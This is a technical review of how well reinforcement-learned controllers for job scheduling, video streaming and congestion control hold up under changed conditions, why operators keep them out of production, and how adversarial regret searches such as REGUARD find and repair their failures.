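I(y) = min over Q of D(Q‖P), subject to E_Q[R] ≥ y

Here Q is any other distribution of conditions, and E_Q[R] is the average cost under Q. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of log(Q/P). It is zero if P and Q are identical and grows as they become more different. A higher stability means conditions have to change more before the controller becomes unacceptable.

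Searching every possible Q sounds hopeless, but the worst one has a simple form. It multiplies the probability of each run by e^(λR), which makes expensive runs more common, and rescales the total to 1. Stability therefore reduces to a search over the single number λ:

I(y) = max over λ of ( λy − log E_P[e^(λR)] )

Estimating the stability requires only a sample of costs from ordinary training conditions. For example, if costs follow an exponential distribution and the unacceptable level is twice the average, the stability is 2 − 1 − log 2, or about 0.31. If the unacceptable level is three times the average, the stability is about 0.90.

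Namkoong and colleagues applied the measure to one simulated server with three types of job, where a job's cost grows with the square of the time it spends in the system. The learned policy was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run value of each action, trained with constant arrival and service rates. They compared it with two hand-written rules, first-in-first-out and an index rule called Gc-μ. Gc-μ takes the oldest waiting job of each type, multiplies the rate at which its cost is rising by the speed at which the server handles that type, and serves the type with the highest result. The threshold for an unacceptable cost was about twice the learned policy's average.

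| Scheduler | Average cost in training conditions | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 1,869 | 0.225 |
| Index rule (Gc-μ) | 1,904 | 0.236 |
| First-in-first-out | 2,337 | 0.108 |

The learned policy had a 1.8% lower cost than the index rule in training conditions, and the index rule was about 5% more stable. Both differences were small, but the stability gap widened as Namkoong and colleagues raised the cost they counted as unacceptable. First-in-first-out, also a hand-written rule, was less than half as stable as the learned policy.

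The calculation gives each scheduler its own worst case, so Namkoong and colleagues also tested all three under the same five simulated changes: a gradual rise in arrivals, a sudden rise, a server that slows down, a slowing server combined with rising arrivals, and demand that goes up and down in cycles. The index rule held up considerably better than the learned policy, even though it kept using the original service speeds after the server had slowed. The comparison is fair because the learned policy had outperformed the rule in the conditions it trained for, and the rule received no extra information about the change. However, the test covered only one small queue and one type of learned policy.

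Estimates of the measure are least certain at high cost limits, where the schedulers differ most. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the estimation error at a moderate limit but reduces it by less at a very high one. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no other estimator can avoid this slower improvement.

### How many rules a learned controller has to beat

*QGym* trained and tested its learned controllers on the same networks, so it does not measure how much they degrade outside their training conditions. It does show how much a headline result can depend on which rules the controllers are compared with. With idling banned, PPO beat the traditional methods in 77% of pairwise comparisons, but this figure counts a win over a poor rule as much as a win over a good one.

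The benchmark includes 20 networks and four traditional rules. In its published averages, PPO had shorter queues than maximum pressure and the fluid policy in 36 of 40 comparisons, but it had shorter queues than MaxWeight on only 9 of the 20 networks. MaxWeight is a simple rule that sends each server to the queue with the highest product of length, waiting cost and service speed. PPO beat all four rules on 4 networks, and on two of those its lead over the best rule was smaller than the standard errors.

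Comparing PPO with the rule that turned out best is unfair to PPO, because an operator has to choose a rule beforehand. Comparing it with MaxWeight alone avoids this problem, and the two perform about equally except in the hospital model, where PPO left an average of about 23,000 patients waiting and MaxWeight left about 440.

*QGym* also reports that PPO gains more when service times are highly variable, but its results do not support this. On all six networks with the more variable service times, the best traditional rule produced shorter queues than PPO.

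### A randomised trial with real viewers

All of the comparisons so far ran in simulators or on a few small test clusters. *Learning in situ* (2020) tested video bitrate selectors on the public. Yan, Ayers and colleagues built Puffer, a free website that streams live television, and randomly assigned each viewing session to a selector without telling the viewer which one. The main experiment covered 637,189 streams over about eight months of 2019.

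Pensieve beat a simple buffer-based rule in its original tests. On Puffer, playback stalled for 0.17% of viewing time with Pensieve and 0.19% with the rule, a difference within the margin of error (13% to 21% of each stall rate). Pensieve's picture quality was lower, at 16.26 decibels against 16.56 for the rule, on a scale that compares each picture with the original.

Differences in stalling are hard to detect because only 4% of streams had any stalls. Yan and colleagues calculate that even a year of video for each selector would not be enough to statistically distinguish a 20% difference in stalling. Earlier studies claimed benefits of 3% to 25% based on recorded traces or on live tests lasting hours or days.

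Pensieve's deficit may have arisen because its training data did not resemble Puffer's connections. Yan and colleagues retrained it on network speeds recorded from Puffer, and the results were similar, but replaying recorded speeds does not reproduce everything a live connection does. In a preprint of the same study, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) add that the rival selectors received the picture quality of every available chunk, while Pensieve received only bitrates and aimed for a high bitrate. The trial measured picture quality, so part of Pensieve's deficit may reflect this difference in goals rather than fragility.

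Pensieve did stall less on connections slower than 6 megabits per second, the range it was designed for, but its video quality was again considerably lower. These connections made up only 16% of viewing time in the preprint's data.

The trial's clearest evidence of fragility comes from another system, Fugu, which uses a neural network to predict how long each chunk will take to arrive and leaves the choice of quality to a conventional planner. Trained on data from Puffer, Fugu beat the simple rule on both measures, with 0.13% of time stalled and 16.64 decibels. Yan and colleagues then trained the same design in a network emulator that replays recorded speeds. On the live site, this version did far worse than every other selector, including the hand-written ones. Both versions used the same planner and network design, so the training conditions are the likely cause.

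By contrast, a predictor trained on Puffer in February performed about as well in August as one retrained every day, even though traffic had changed over those six months.

### Fragile policies and weak rules

Khilji and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the learned policy ended up doing worse than the rule, but that can happen without the policy having degraded more. Subtracting the normal-conditions column of their results from the other columns shows which degraded more. With longer jobs, Rossi lost 20.2 cost units relative to the threshold rule and 20.8 relative to the HPA equivalent. The loss is almost the same against a weak rule and a strong one, so it probably reflects Rossi's own sensitivity to long jobs. Under lag, however, both rules lost more than Rossi did, though the HPA equivalent lost only about 55 units, compared with over 1,000 for the threshold rule.

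Rossi's sensitivity to long jobs is thus modest evidence of fragility. The learned scheduler that lost to the index rule after five changes in conditions is stronger evidence, as is the emulator-trained version of Fugu. Decima's earlier loss to the tuned fair scheduler, when jobs arrived faster than in training, is weaker evidence than these two because Decima's designers had retuned only the fair scheduler.

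Weak baselines account for most of Rossi's 965-unit lead under lag, part of DeepRM's lead under lag, and much of the 77% in *QGym*, so none of these results is evidence that learned policies tolerate unfamiliar conditions. Pensieve's result on Puffer is inconclusive because its training data, inputs and goal all differed from what the trial measured. Decima's result under lag is also inconclusive, because which policy does better depends on the strength of the lag.

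Whether a person wrote the controller is a poor predictor of how much it will degrade when conditions change. The index rule adapts to a surge because it acts on how long jobs have already waited and needs no forecast of arrivals. HPA tolerates old readings because its designers made it slow to remove replicas. First-in-first-out and the plain threshold rule have no such protection, and both did worse than a learned policy when conditions changed.

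## Why operators keep learned policies out of production

An operator who replaces a working rule with a learned policy usually stands to gain a few percent on average, but takes on an extra risk of an outage that nobody can quantify. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), a paper on machine learning inside systems software, points out that engineers judge systems software by its worst-case bounds and by the delay of its slowest 1% or 0.1% of requests. A high average reward in training gives them no assurance about either.

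### How rare an outage must be

A small calculation shows how much the risk matters. All of its figures are illustrative. Suppose a service costs $10 million a year to run and a learned policy saves 3% of that, or $300,000. Retraining the policy, monitoring it and keeping someone on call costs $150,000 a year. If one outage costs $1 million and the policy causes r more outages a year than the rule would have, the switch pays when

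300,000 − 150,000 > 1,000,000 × r

The policy must therefore cause no more than 0.15 extra outages a year, or one every 6.7 years. If each outage costs ten times as much, the limit becomes one every 67 years.

| Cost of one outage | Longest run between extra outages that still loses money, ignoring upkeep | The same, with upkeep of $150,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3.3 years | 6.7 years |
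| $10 million | 33 years | 67 years |

An ordinary trial is too short to establish such a low rate. If extra outages happen at random at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). To rule out a rate of 0.15 a year with 95% confidence, the service has to run for 20 years without an extra outage. Ruling out the lower rate for the $10 million outage takes 200 years. Twenty similar services could collect 20 years of experience in a single year, but only if their outages are independent, and a traffic surge or a bad software update can affect all of them at once.

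Neither a learned policy nor a new hand-written rule has a 20-year record, but engineers can read a hand-written rule, and the one already in place may have run for years. If designers retrain a policy every week, its record restarts every week, because earlier versions were running during the outage-free months.

Upkeep probably costs almost as much for a small service as for a large one, so the size of the service also matters. With these figures, a 3% saving on a $5 million service would barely cover the upkeep, while on a $1 billion service the upkeep would use up only 0.5% of the saving. This may be one reason why well-documented deployments come from companies the size of Google and Facebook, although such companies also publish more about their systems than most.

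### Policies that engineers cannot read or patch

When a rule-based controller misbehaves, an engineer can look for the line responsible and change it. A neural network has no such line, and retraining it to fix one situation can alter what it does in others. Engineers at Google named a broader version of this problem "changing anything changes everything". *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gives their example, in which changing one input's default value from 0 to −1 can drastically change the behaviour of the whole system.

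Explainability tools, which try to show why a model produced a given output, have not solved this in practice. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) reports interviews with 42 practitioners, only one of whom said they used such tools in production to increase trust. Several distrusted the explanations because they did not always make sense. Another, whose application faced regulatory constraints, preferred a model that was interpretable to begin with.

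Operators also want to know when a controller is outside the conditions it can handle, and a neural network's output doesn't normally show this. *Digital Twin Network* (2022) notes that a neural network can be overconfident about the value of an action. Network operators then have no confidence interval they can use to decide when to intervene.

Every time the workload changes, operators have to ask again whether a learned policy still works. Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers responsible for machine learning models in production and found that deployment needed a lot of human supervision, though they had expected it to need little. The engineers retrained models on a regular schedule to keep up with changing data, gradually released new versions to more users, and wrote elaborate rules to block bad outputs. They took turns being on call, and some complained of fatigue from too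 many alerts. *Defining AI-Native Systems* calls operators' reluctance reasonable, because the bookkeeping never ends and the gains rarely cover the lifetime maintenance cost.

Policies differ in how often they need retraining. The version of Fugu trained on Puffer in February still performed well in August, so a fixed retraining schedule may not be worthwhile in some systems.

The interviews are indirect evidence about controllers, because the engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study worked on applications such as chatbots, autonomous vehicles and finance, where a bad output does not usually leave a backlog. Deployment decisions at companies that already had a learned policy are more direct evidence.

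### Facebook's three-parameter video rule

Facebook tested learned video bitrate control on its own web platform. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network called ABRL in a simulator, using more than 100,000 recorded viewing sessions. Its inputs were the predicted network speed, the amount of video in the buffer and the file sizes available for the next chunk. (Hongzi Mao and Mohammad Alizadeh worked on this project as well, this time with Facebook's own staff.)

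The network never ran in viewers' browsers. When the team plotted its decisions, they found that these were roughly linear in speed and buffer level, so they fitted a formula to them:

intended size = a × predicted speed + b × buffer level + c

The player calculates the intended size and picks the highest available quality below it. The policy consists of three numbers, so an engineer can check its behaviour directly. For instance, if a is positive, a slower connection never leads to a higher quality at the same buffer level. The team cited understanding, maintenance and safety as reasons for the translation.

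In simulation, the formula performed slightly worse than the network on average, with a stall rate 0.8% higher and picture quality 0.6% lower. The 95th percentile of its stall rate was 8.9% higher. Accepting this is surprising if operators care most about the worst cases, and it suggests that the team placed a high value on being able to read the rule.

In a week-long live trial with more than 30 million sessions, the formula raised bitrate by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4% compared with Facebook's existing hand-tuned rule. On connections slower than 500 kilobits per second, it raised bitrate by 5.9% and reduced stalls by 2.4%. The bitrate gain was statistically clear every day. The trial is good evidence of a small average improvement, but a week is much too short to measure rare failures.

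When Mao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the simple formula, a linear policy, from the start, it did worse than the existing rule. They attribute this to the difficulty this kind of training has in finding a good simple policy, even when one exists. The neural network was therefore useful as a step towards the formula, even though viewers' browsers never ran the network.

Mao and colleagues consider Bayesian optimisation more practical than their own method, reinforcement learning, for a simple policy with a fixed form. Bayesian optimisation tries a few settings, fits a statistical model to the results and uses the model to choose the next settings. The researchers expect reinforcement learning to become more useful with richer inputs, such as the viewer's region or the content of the video, which engineers cannot easily work into a rule. A three-parameter formula could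 not use those inputs well either, so the larger gains would probably require deploying the network itself.

### Readable code in Google's scheduler

Google also chose a short formula for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. When a machine runs out of one resource, whatever it has left of the others is stranded. If all its processors are busy, for example, no further job can use its free memory. Borg ranks the machines that could run a waiting job, and a better ranking leaves less capacity stranded.

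Google found the new ranking with AlphaEvolve, a system in which large language models propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into the next round of prompts. For Borg, the evaluator was a simulator based on past snapshots of Google's workloads and machines.

The resulting function fits in a few lines. Let p be the job's processor requirement as a share of the machine's free processors, and m its memory requirement as a share of the free memory. The machine's score is

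−(p + m + m/p + p/m)

and a higher score is better. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 when the two shares are equal, so the function favours machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly. Take a job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free scores −2.5. One with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free scores about −4.9, and placing the job there would leave 56 gigabytes of memory with only 2 processors to use it.

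Engineers can also find weaknesses in the function by reading it. It divides by m, so a job that requested no memory would cause an error. Borg may never pass it such a job, but an engineer can spot the problem in a minute and fix it with one extra line. Finding the equivalent problem in a neural network would take a systematic search.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) says that Google chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The paper calls these qualities essential for a mission-critical system. Its account of the scheduler gives no figures for the reinforcement learning alternative, so the size of the performance difference is unknown.

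The function can also do little harm. Borg first determines which machines are available and able to run the job, and the function only ranks those, so a bad ranking can waste capacity but can't send a job to a machine that lacks room for it.

Google tested the function on recent workloads that the search had not used, then rolled it out to its entire fleet. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the function had been in production for over a year by May 2025 and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google Cloud repeats the figure in describing AlphaEvolve as a product for other businesses. All of these accounts come from Google, and no outside group has access to the fleet to check them.

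### How far readable code can replace a neural policy

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) traces the idea of representing policies as programs to two methods from 2018, years before AlphaEvolve. PIRL uses a neural network to guide a search through programs in a restricted language. VIPER copies a trained policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that other software can verify. Language models have since replaced the hand-designed search methods.

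The results on standard control problems are promising but few. In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave a language model images of how each program behaved so it could identify failures and revise the code. On two tasks, the programs performed about as well as policies trained with PPO. Two tasks are too few to show that code can match neural networks on something as complicated as Decima's scheduling problem.

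A policy written as readable code also depends on its training conditions, because a situation missing from the simulator has no influence on which program the search keeps. The fixed hedging timeout shows that a one-line rule can start an overload that never clears. Readable code gives engineers the chance to notice the danger before deployment and to repair it quickly afterwards. That advantage shrinks as the programs get longer, and a search that rewards only performance does nothing to keep them short.

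### Learned parts inside conventional controllers

Other companies keep the existing controller and let a learned component adjust part of it. Meta's production system for bidding on advertisements uses reinforcement learning to tune the parameters of an existing controller, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

Most factory processes rely on PID controllers, which correct an error based on its current size, its accumulated total over time and its rate of change. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) recommends reinforcement learning for tuning these controllers, partly because the trusted PID controller stays in place. Plants also have existing automatic tuning methods to compare it with. A learned tuner can still choose bad settings, so this arrangement limits the damage only if someone also restricts the settings it can choose.

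*GenAI for Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in memory management. Learned controllers there are usually combined with rule-based safety checks, explicit enforcement of service-level objectives and a deterministic fallback controller, because a spike in delay is still too harmful to risk.

Despite operators' reluctance, some learned components have reached production. *Defining AI-Native Systems* lists learned admission to flash caches in data centres, learned eviction in a large content-delivery network (which stores copies of popular files close to users) and learned placement of virtual machines. But it describes these as separate solutions to specific problems, each expensive and closely supervised.

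*Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (2025), a review of learned scheduling, lists four learning-augmented systems in operational use and five that ran only in experiments or on testbeds. One of the five appears to be Decima. The review selects cases to show what is possible, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common such schedulers are.

Claims of deployment also need checking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists four things to check: what the learned part controlled, how it reached production, what guardrails and fallbacks surrounded it, and how the operator measured its effect. Few cases meet this standard, because many results described as "real-world" come only from simulators or historical data. The Borg function meets most of it, though Google has published little about how it measured the 0.7%. Facebook's trial is strongest on measurement,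 because it compared the two rules on live traffic at the same time.

### Other reasons for the slow uptake

Perhaps operators don't need learned policies. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Networking* (2017) warned researchers that network operators may already have simpler tools that work as well. Facebook's result partly supports this, since 1.6% is a small gain for a large engineering effort. To find a suitable reward function, for example, the team began with 64 random settings, each of which needed its own training run. But the gain on slow connections was more than three times as large, and the Borg function improved on the rule that Google already had in production, so existing rules leave some room for improvement even though they are good.

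Integration may be the bigger obstacle. Facebook's player chooses the video quality inside the viewer's browser, because asking a server each time would add delay. Mao and colleagues tested their policy on the web platform because its code could change quickly, whereas mobile apps receive updates in batches. They made this choice even though they expected larger gains on mobile networks, where speeds vary more. Staffing is another constraint, since few people have the required expertise in both machine learning and systems.

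Evidence from developers supports this explanation to some extent. *Deploying Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2023) examined 357 questions about deployment on the programming forum Stack Overflow. The most common problems involved the agent's environment, and the hardest involved communication between components. But people post questions about projects they have already started, so such data would not include companies that rejected a learned policy as too risky.

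*From Technical Excellence to Practical Adoption* (2025) reports a different order of barriers for a software trace analysis tool at the telecommunications company Ericsson. Of the respondents, 77.5% named the quality of the results and their trust in them as a main barrier to adoption, 75.0% named the learning curve and required expertise, and 55.0% named integration with existing tools. This tool advises people, and trust should matter at least as much for a controller that acts without human approval.

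Researchers may also be producing evidence that is of little use to operators. Khilji and colleagues observe that learned policies beat rules in simulation but have not replaced the rules that scale services up and down in production, even where the infrastructure to deploy learned policies exists. An operator who has seen a learned policy's advantage shrink against a stronger rule has good reason to discount the next reported advantage. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) finds a similar problem with AI tools for engineering design, where companies cannot easily estimate the return on their investment without standard comparisons against classical methods.

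The popular claim that 90% of machine learning models never reach production is anecdotal and makes the problem look worse than it is. Shankar and colleagues consider the figure misguided because engineers produce many experimental versions and intend to deploy only the best. Even a successful team can therefore be expected to deploy a small share of its models.

No study measures how much each of these causes contributes, but the Google and Facebook cases isolate one of them. Both companies had the staff, the infrastructure and a measurable gain, but deployed a formula that their engineers could read.

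### What a robustness guarantee would change

A proof could show that a learned policy keeps the backlog below a fixed limit under every workload in a stated range. For outages caused by runaway queues within that range, r in the illustrative calculation would then fall to zero, and the operator would no longer need 20 years of experience to justify a 3% saving. The proof would also state operating limits, which a neural network alone lacks. If the workload changed, the operator would only have to check whether it was still within the range. Retraining the policy would require a new proof.

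If the backlog were guaranteed to stay under a limit, engineers would have less need to read the policy to check that it is safe. They would still want to read it when it performs badly within that limit, for instance when one customer's jobs are always slow, because the guarantee doesn't help them find the cause.

Upkeep and integration would cost as much as before, or more if each new version has to pass a verifier. In the example, a policy that never causes an outage earns $150,000 a year after upkeep, but it would lose money if upkeep rose above $300,000 a year.

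Someone also has to take responsibility for deploying a learned policy. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026), written for a particle physics laboratory in the United States, plans for a sign-off process and reproducible models. Under these plans, each automation should give operators clear alarms and, where necessary, controls of their own, whether or not it uses machine learning. The manufacturing roadmap notes that it is unclear who would sign off a design produced by a black-box system. Aviation regulators require an auditable chain of evidence. A proof could form part of that evidence, but a person or an institution would still have to accept it.

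The operator would still have to find out whether the policy saves 3%, since a policy can keep every queue short and be no better than the rule it replaces. The saving is much easier to measure than the outage rate. With enough traffic, a live comparison like Facebook's can measure it in about a week.

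## Searching for the conditions in which a policy fails, and repairing it

A week-long live comparison is unlikely to include conditions that arise once in several years. Engineers can look for such conditions before deployment in a simulator or in an emulator, which sends real network traffic over an artificial link. They usually replay recorded traces. For example, *GENET* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested video policies on 600 recordings of American broadband and Norwegian mobile connections.

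Recordings contain few rare sequences, so testing a policy on them can miss failures. Suppose a video policy fails only when the connection is very slow for five chunks in a row, and each chunk independently has a one-in-ten chance of a very slow connection. A 48-chunk video then has about a 1-in-2,500 chance of containing such a run, and there is a 79% chance that none of the 600 recordings contains one. The policy could pass the test and still fail about 400 times a day on a service that streams a million videos daily. Longer sequences are rarer still, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

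### Why a search for the lowest reward finds outages

A search can generate bad conditions that recordings may not contain. The simplest search varies the conditions and keeps those in which the controller earns the least reward. However, no controller earns much reward on a link that barely works, so this search tends to find outages.

In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained an adversarial reinforcement learning agent to harm a congestion controller by setting the capacity of its link at every step. When the adversary could choose any capacity between 1 and 96 megabits per second, it kept jumping from one extreme to the other. This hurt the controller badly, but real links rarely behave like that, and the result gave the controller's designers little to fix.

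Chen and colleagues therefore limited the average change in capacity to 48 megabits per second per step. The limit is loose, since capacities drawn at random from the same range change by about 32 on average. They also penalised the adversary whenever the queueing delay fell below its level under random conditions. A controller can shorten the queue by sending less, so low throughput with a short queue may be a reasonable trade-off rather than a failure.

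Two earlier projects had also automated the search. Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, looked for conditions in which a protocol does badly "though good performance is feasible to attain". Ray and Seshan (2022), in *CC-Fuzz*, used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most damaging traces. It found a bug that permanently stalls BBR, a hand-written congestion controller that estimates the link's capacity and minimum delay and sets its sending rate from the two. A permanent stall is clearly a fault, but to judge whether a slow controller is at fault, a tester needs to know how fast another controller would have been under the same conditions.

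### Regret

Regret measures that difference. Let e be a scenario, meaning a complete sequence of network conditions or job arrivals, and let J(π; e) be the total reward that policy π can expect in it. If Π is a set of reference controllers, the regret of the learned policy π is

R(e) = max over π′ in Π of J(π′; e) − J(π; e)

Suppose the learned policy earns 2 points on an almost dead link, where the best reference earns 3, and 40 points on a working link with occasional packet loss, where the best reference earns 90. The policy's regret is the gap between its score and the reference's, so it is 1 on the almost dead link and 50 on the working link. Searching for the highest regret therefore finds the working link, where a better controller would have helped, while searching for the lowest reward finds the almost dead one.

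The idea predates its best-known recent use. Gilad and colleagues ran such a search in 2019, which Xia and colleagues describe as maximising regret, the gap between the policy's performance and the best possible, with a penalty for abrupt changes in bandwidth. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, instead class it among the searches for low reward. Xia and colleagues' description better fits the aim that Gilad and colleagues stated.

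Finding the best possible behaviour often takes too much computation, so Xia and colleagues compare the learned policy with a hand-written rule. The search results therefore depend on the rule's weaknesses. For example, Cubic, a common congestion controller, treats every lost packet as a sign of congestion and slows down. A search that uses Cubic as its only reference will find little regret on links with random packet loss, because Cubic does badly there too.

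### REGUARD's two-level search

REGUARD, the system that Hè, Jin and Apostolaki built at Princeton, reduces this dependence by using several reference controllers at once. Before the system runs its two nested steps, the operator defines which scenarios are feasible, for instance by capping packet loss at 0.01% or limiting how quickly capacity can change.

In the outer step, a reinforcement learning agent builds a scenario piece by piece. It observes the tested policy's state, chooses the next condition, and receives the regret as its reward. For Pensieve, the agent chooses the bandwidth, and for Park's load balancer, it chooses the next job's arrival time and size. For Sage, a congestion controller that learned from recordings of many hand-written controllers, it chooses the capacity and, in some set-ups, also the packet loss and delay.

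The inner step finds the best reference controller for that scenario. For Sage, REGUARD runs BBR, Cubic and the older rule NewReno alongside the learned policy, each in its own emulated network so that their packets never share a queue. All four networks change at the same moment. For the load balancer, REGUARD copies the simulator's state and gives the same jobs to three rules: shortest queue, fastest server, and least completion time, which picks the server that would finish the job soonest.

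For Pensieve, the reference is a calculation that tries every combination of qualities for the next few chunks and keeps the best. It uses the bandwidth that each of those chunks will receive, which no real player has in advance, so some of Pensieve's regret is unavoidable.

### What the lower bound proves

The regret that REGUARD measures is a lower bound on the policy's worst-case regret, for two simple reasons. The worst feasible scenario must be at least as bad as the one the search found. The best controller in the reference class must also do at least as well as the one REGUARD used. If REGUARD finds a regret of 40 points, the operator therefore knows that a feasible scenario with a regret of at least 40 exists. (In an emulator the figure also carries some random error, because two runs of the same scenario can differ.)

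The operator does not know whether the worst case is 41 or 400. Hè and colleagues prove that

R(found) ≥ R(worst) − ε − δ

where ε is the amount by which the outer search falls short of its best possible result, and δ is the amount by which the reference falls short of the best controller in the worst scenario. The proof holds for any search, good or bad, because a bad search simply has a large ε. Hè and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show that any particular learning algorithm keeps ε small.

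Chen and colleagues' results suggest that ε can be large, because their search for conditions that hurt Cubic missed far worse ones. The adversary trained against Cubic reduced Cubic's use of the link to 86.8% of capacity. A trace from a different adversary, trained against TCP Vegas, reduced Cubic's use to 75.7% and still met the delay requirement.

The hedging policy from the earlier simulation shows how δ can hide a failure. In a deep backlog, only one of its seven options, no hedging, could drain the queues. If the reference set contained only rules that use the other six options, the timeouts, every rule in it would fail along with the policy and the regret would be close to zero. Adding the rule "never hedge" to the set would expose the failure.

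A lower bound can thus prove that a failure exists, but it can never prove that no failure remains, however long the search runs.

### Avoidable failures in three controllers

Hè and colleagues report losses of 43% to 64% across the three policies, but in their detailed results they give percentages for only two, and these measure different things.

| Policy | Measure of the average gap | Ordinary traces | Best other method | REGUARD |
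|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | Reward lost relative to the best reference | 1.7% | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Park's load balancer | Extra completion time relative to the best reference | 0.3% | 7.1% | 43.5% |
| Pensieve | Logarithm of the reward gap | 1.09 | 4.00 | 4.84 |

Among the other methods, random sampling of conditions worked best for Sage and Pensieve, ahead of three purpose-built searches, including Genet. For Pensieve, those three searches found gaps of 1.19 to 1.29, barely above the gaps on ordinary traces. Random sampling drew from the full range of each condition, so the width of the range may matter as much as the quality of the search.

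Sage's reward gives a weight of 0.60 to the share of capacity used and 0.25 to low delay, and deducts up to 0.15 for packet loss, so a perfect score is 0.85. A sender that transmits almost nothing still gets the 0.25 for low delay, losing about 71% of the perfect score. Sage's 70.2% loss in REGUARD's worst scenario is therefore close to a complete collapse.

The collapse is clearer in throughput alone. In one scenario with high capacity and intermittent packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94% lower than BBR's. In another, capacity fell suddenly from 150 to 5 megabits per second, and Sage cut the data it allowed in flight from 261 packets to 11. Sage took more than nine seconds to return to half its earlier level. BBR also cut back, but returned to half its earlier level within 50 milliseconds.

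Park's load balancer failed when short bursts of large jobs preceded a stream of small ones. In one such stretch, it sent 97.3% of the smallest jobs to slow servers while fast servers were idle. Under the same arrivals, the least-completion-time rule sent 81.1% of the smallest jobs to fast servers. Across all of REGUARD's scenarios for the load balancer, a single slow server received 76.3% of the jobs, compared with 5.6% on ordinary workloads, and at least one fast server was idle at 98% of decisions. This may be an extreme form of a behavior learned in training, keeping one server free for small jobs. It also wastes capacity, which can make a queue unstable.

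Pensieve's gap is harder to interpret. Hè and colleagues give it as a logarithm, 4.84. Their reported ratios imply base 10, so the gap is about 69,000 points of reward. Each second of stalling lowers the reward by 4.3 points. If the gap is a total for the whole scenario, as their formula implies, it corresponds to about four and a half hours of extra stalling.

In the most extreme decision, the link carried 0.001 megabits per second, and Pensieve chose the highest quality while the reference chose the lowest. One second of video takes 72 minutes to download at the highest quality and five minutes at the lowest, so the viewer sees a frozen picture either way. Regret is supposed to exclude outages, but the penalty for stalling has no upper limit, so two controllers that both fail can still score thousands of points apart.

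A link this slow is also far outside Pensieve's training range, which went no lower than 0.2 megabits per second. An operator would learn more from a search with a realistic minimum bandwidth. But Pensieve did have a systematic fault in these scenarios. The average quality it chose was 53% higher than the reference's, and it kept choosing high qualities after several slow downloads in a row.

### The same kind of search against hand-written rules

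REGUARD searched only for failures of learned policies, so its results do not show that hand-written rules are safer. Chen and colleagues trained adversaries against both learned and hand-written congestion controllers and found that the learned ones' link utilization fell less. Orca, which adds a learned agent to a conventional controller, used 12 percentage points less of the link in its worst trace than under random conditions. The drop was 7 points for Canopy, a learned controller whose training includes formal verification, and between 17 and 30 points for four hand-written controllers.

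TCP LP, the controller that lost 30 points, is designed to give way to other traffic at the first sign of delay, which partly explains its loss. The comparison also depends on the trace. On the trace built against Cubic, Cubic used slightly more of the link than Orca (86.8% versus 85.5%) and kept a much shorter queue, with a delay of 44 milliseconds versus 72. On the trace built against Canopy, Orca used 90.1% of the link and Cubic used 76.7%, with similar delays.

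Chen and colleagues attribute the learned controllers' advantage to faster reactions. Orca changed the amount of data in flight far more sharply than Cubic did, and its changes followed the link's capacity more closely. This is good evidence that learned controllers can cope with rapidly changing capacity. It does not contradict the failures REGUARD found, because Chen and colleagues tested Orca and Canopy, while REGUARD tested other learned controllers, including Sage.

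### Retraining on the failures

The obvious repair is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the policy on the scenarios in which it failed. When Hè and colleagues tried this with Sage, fine-tuning recovered only part of the lost throughput in the lossy scenario and reduced throughput on normal benchmarks, because it changed weights that the network also used in situations Sage already handled well.

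Other forms of retraining were also tried on all three policies. In the worst cases, the gap on ordinary traces grew by 24% for Pensieve, by 81% for the load balancer, and about fifteenfold for Sage, which would take Sage's gap from 1.7% to roughly 25%.

Sage's poor result may be partly due to its retraining data, which were recordings of its own behaviour in the failing scenarios. If Sage always backed off too far, those recordings contain few examples of the better action. Its original training data came from many hand-written controllers, which would have covered a wider range of actions.

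Chen and colleagues had more success with Orca, which can be trained in an emulator. They drew 20% of the training traces from their adversaries and the rest from ordinary conditions. On an adversarial trace, Orca's link utilisation rose from 85.5% to 91.7%, and its queueing delay fell from 62 to 58 milliseconds. Utilisation on ordinary traces changed by about one percentage point or less. However, queueing delay on the synthetic traces rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds, which matters for video calls even if utilisation is unchanged. Fine-tuning can therefore avoid the damage seen in Sage, but it may still worsen performance in ways that a single headline measure doesn't show.

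### Curriculum training

Genet runs its search throughout training rather than after a finished policy fails. This is a form of curriculum learning, in which the training conditions change as the policy improves. Xia and colleagues designed Genet to address a tradeoff in ordinary training. A policy trained on a narrow range of conditions fails outside that range, but widening the range quickly shrinks the policy's average advantage over hand-written rules.

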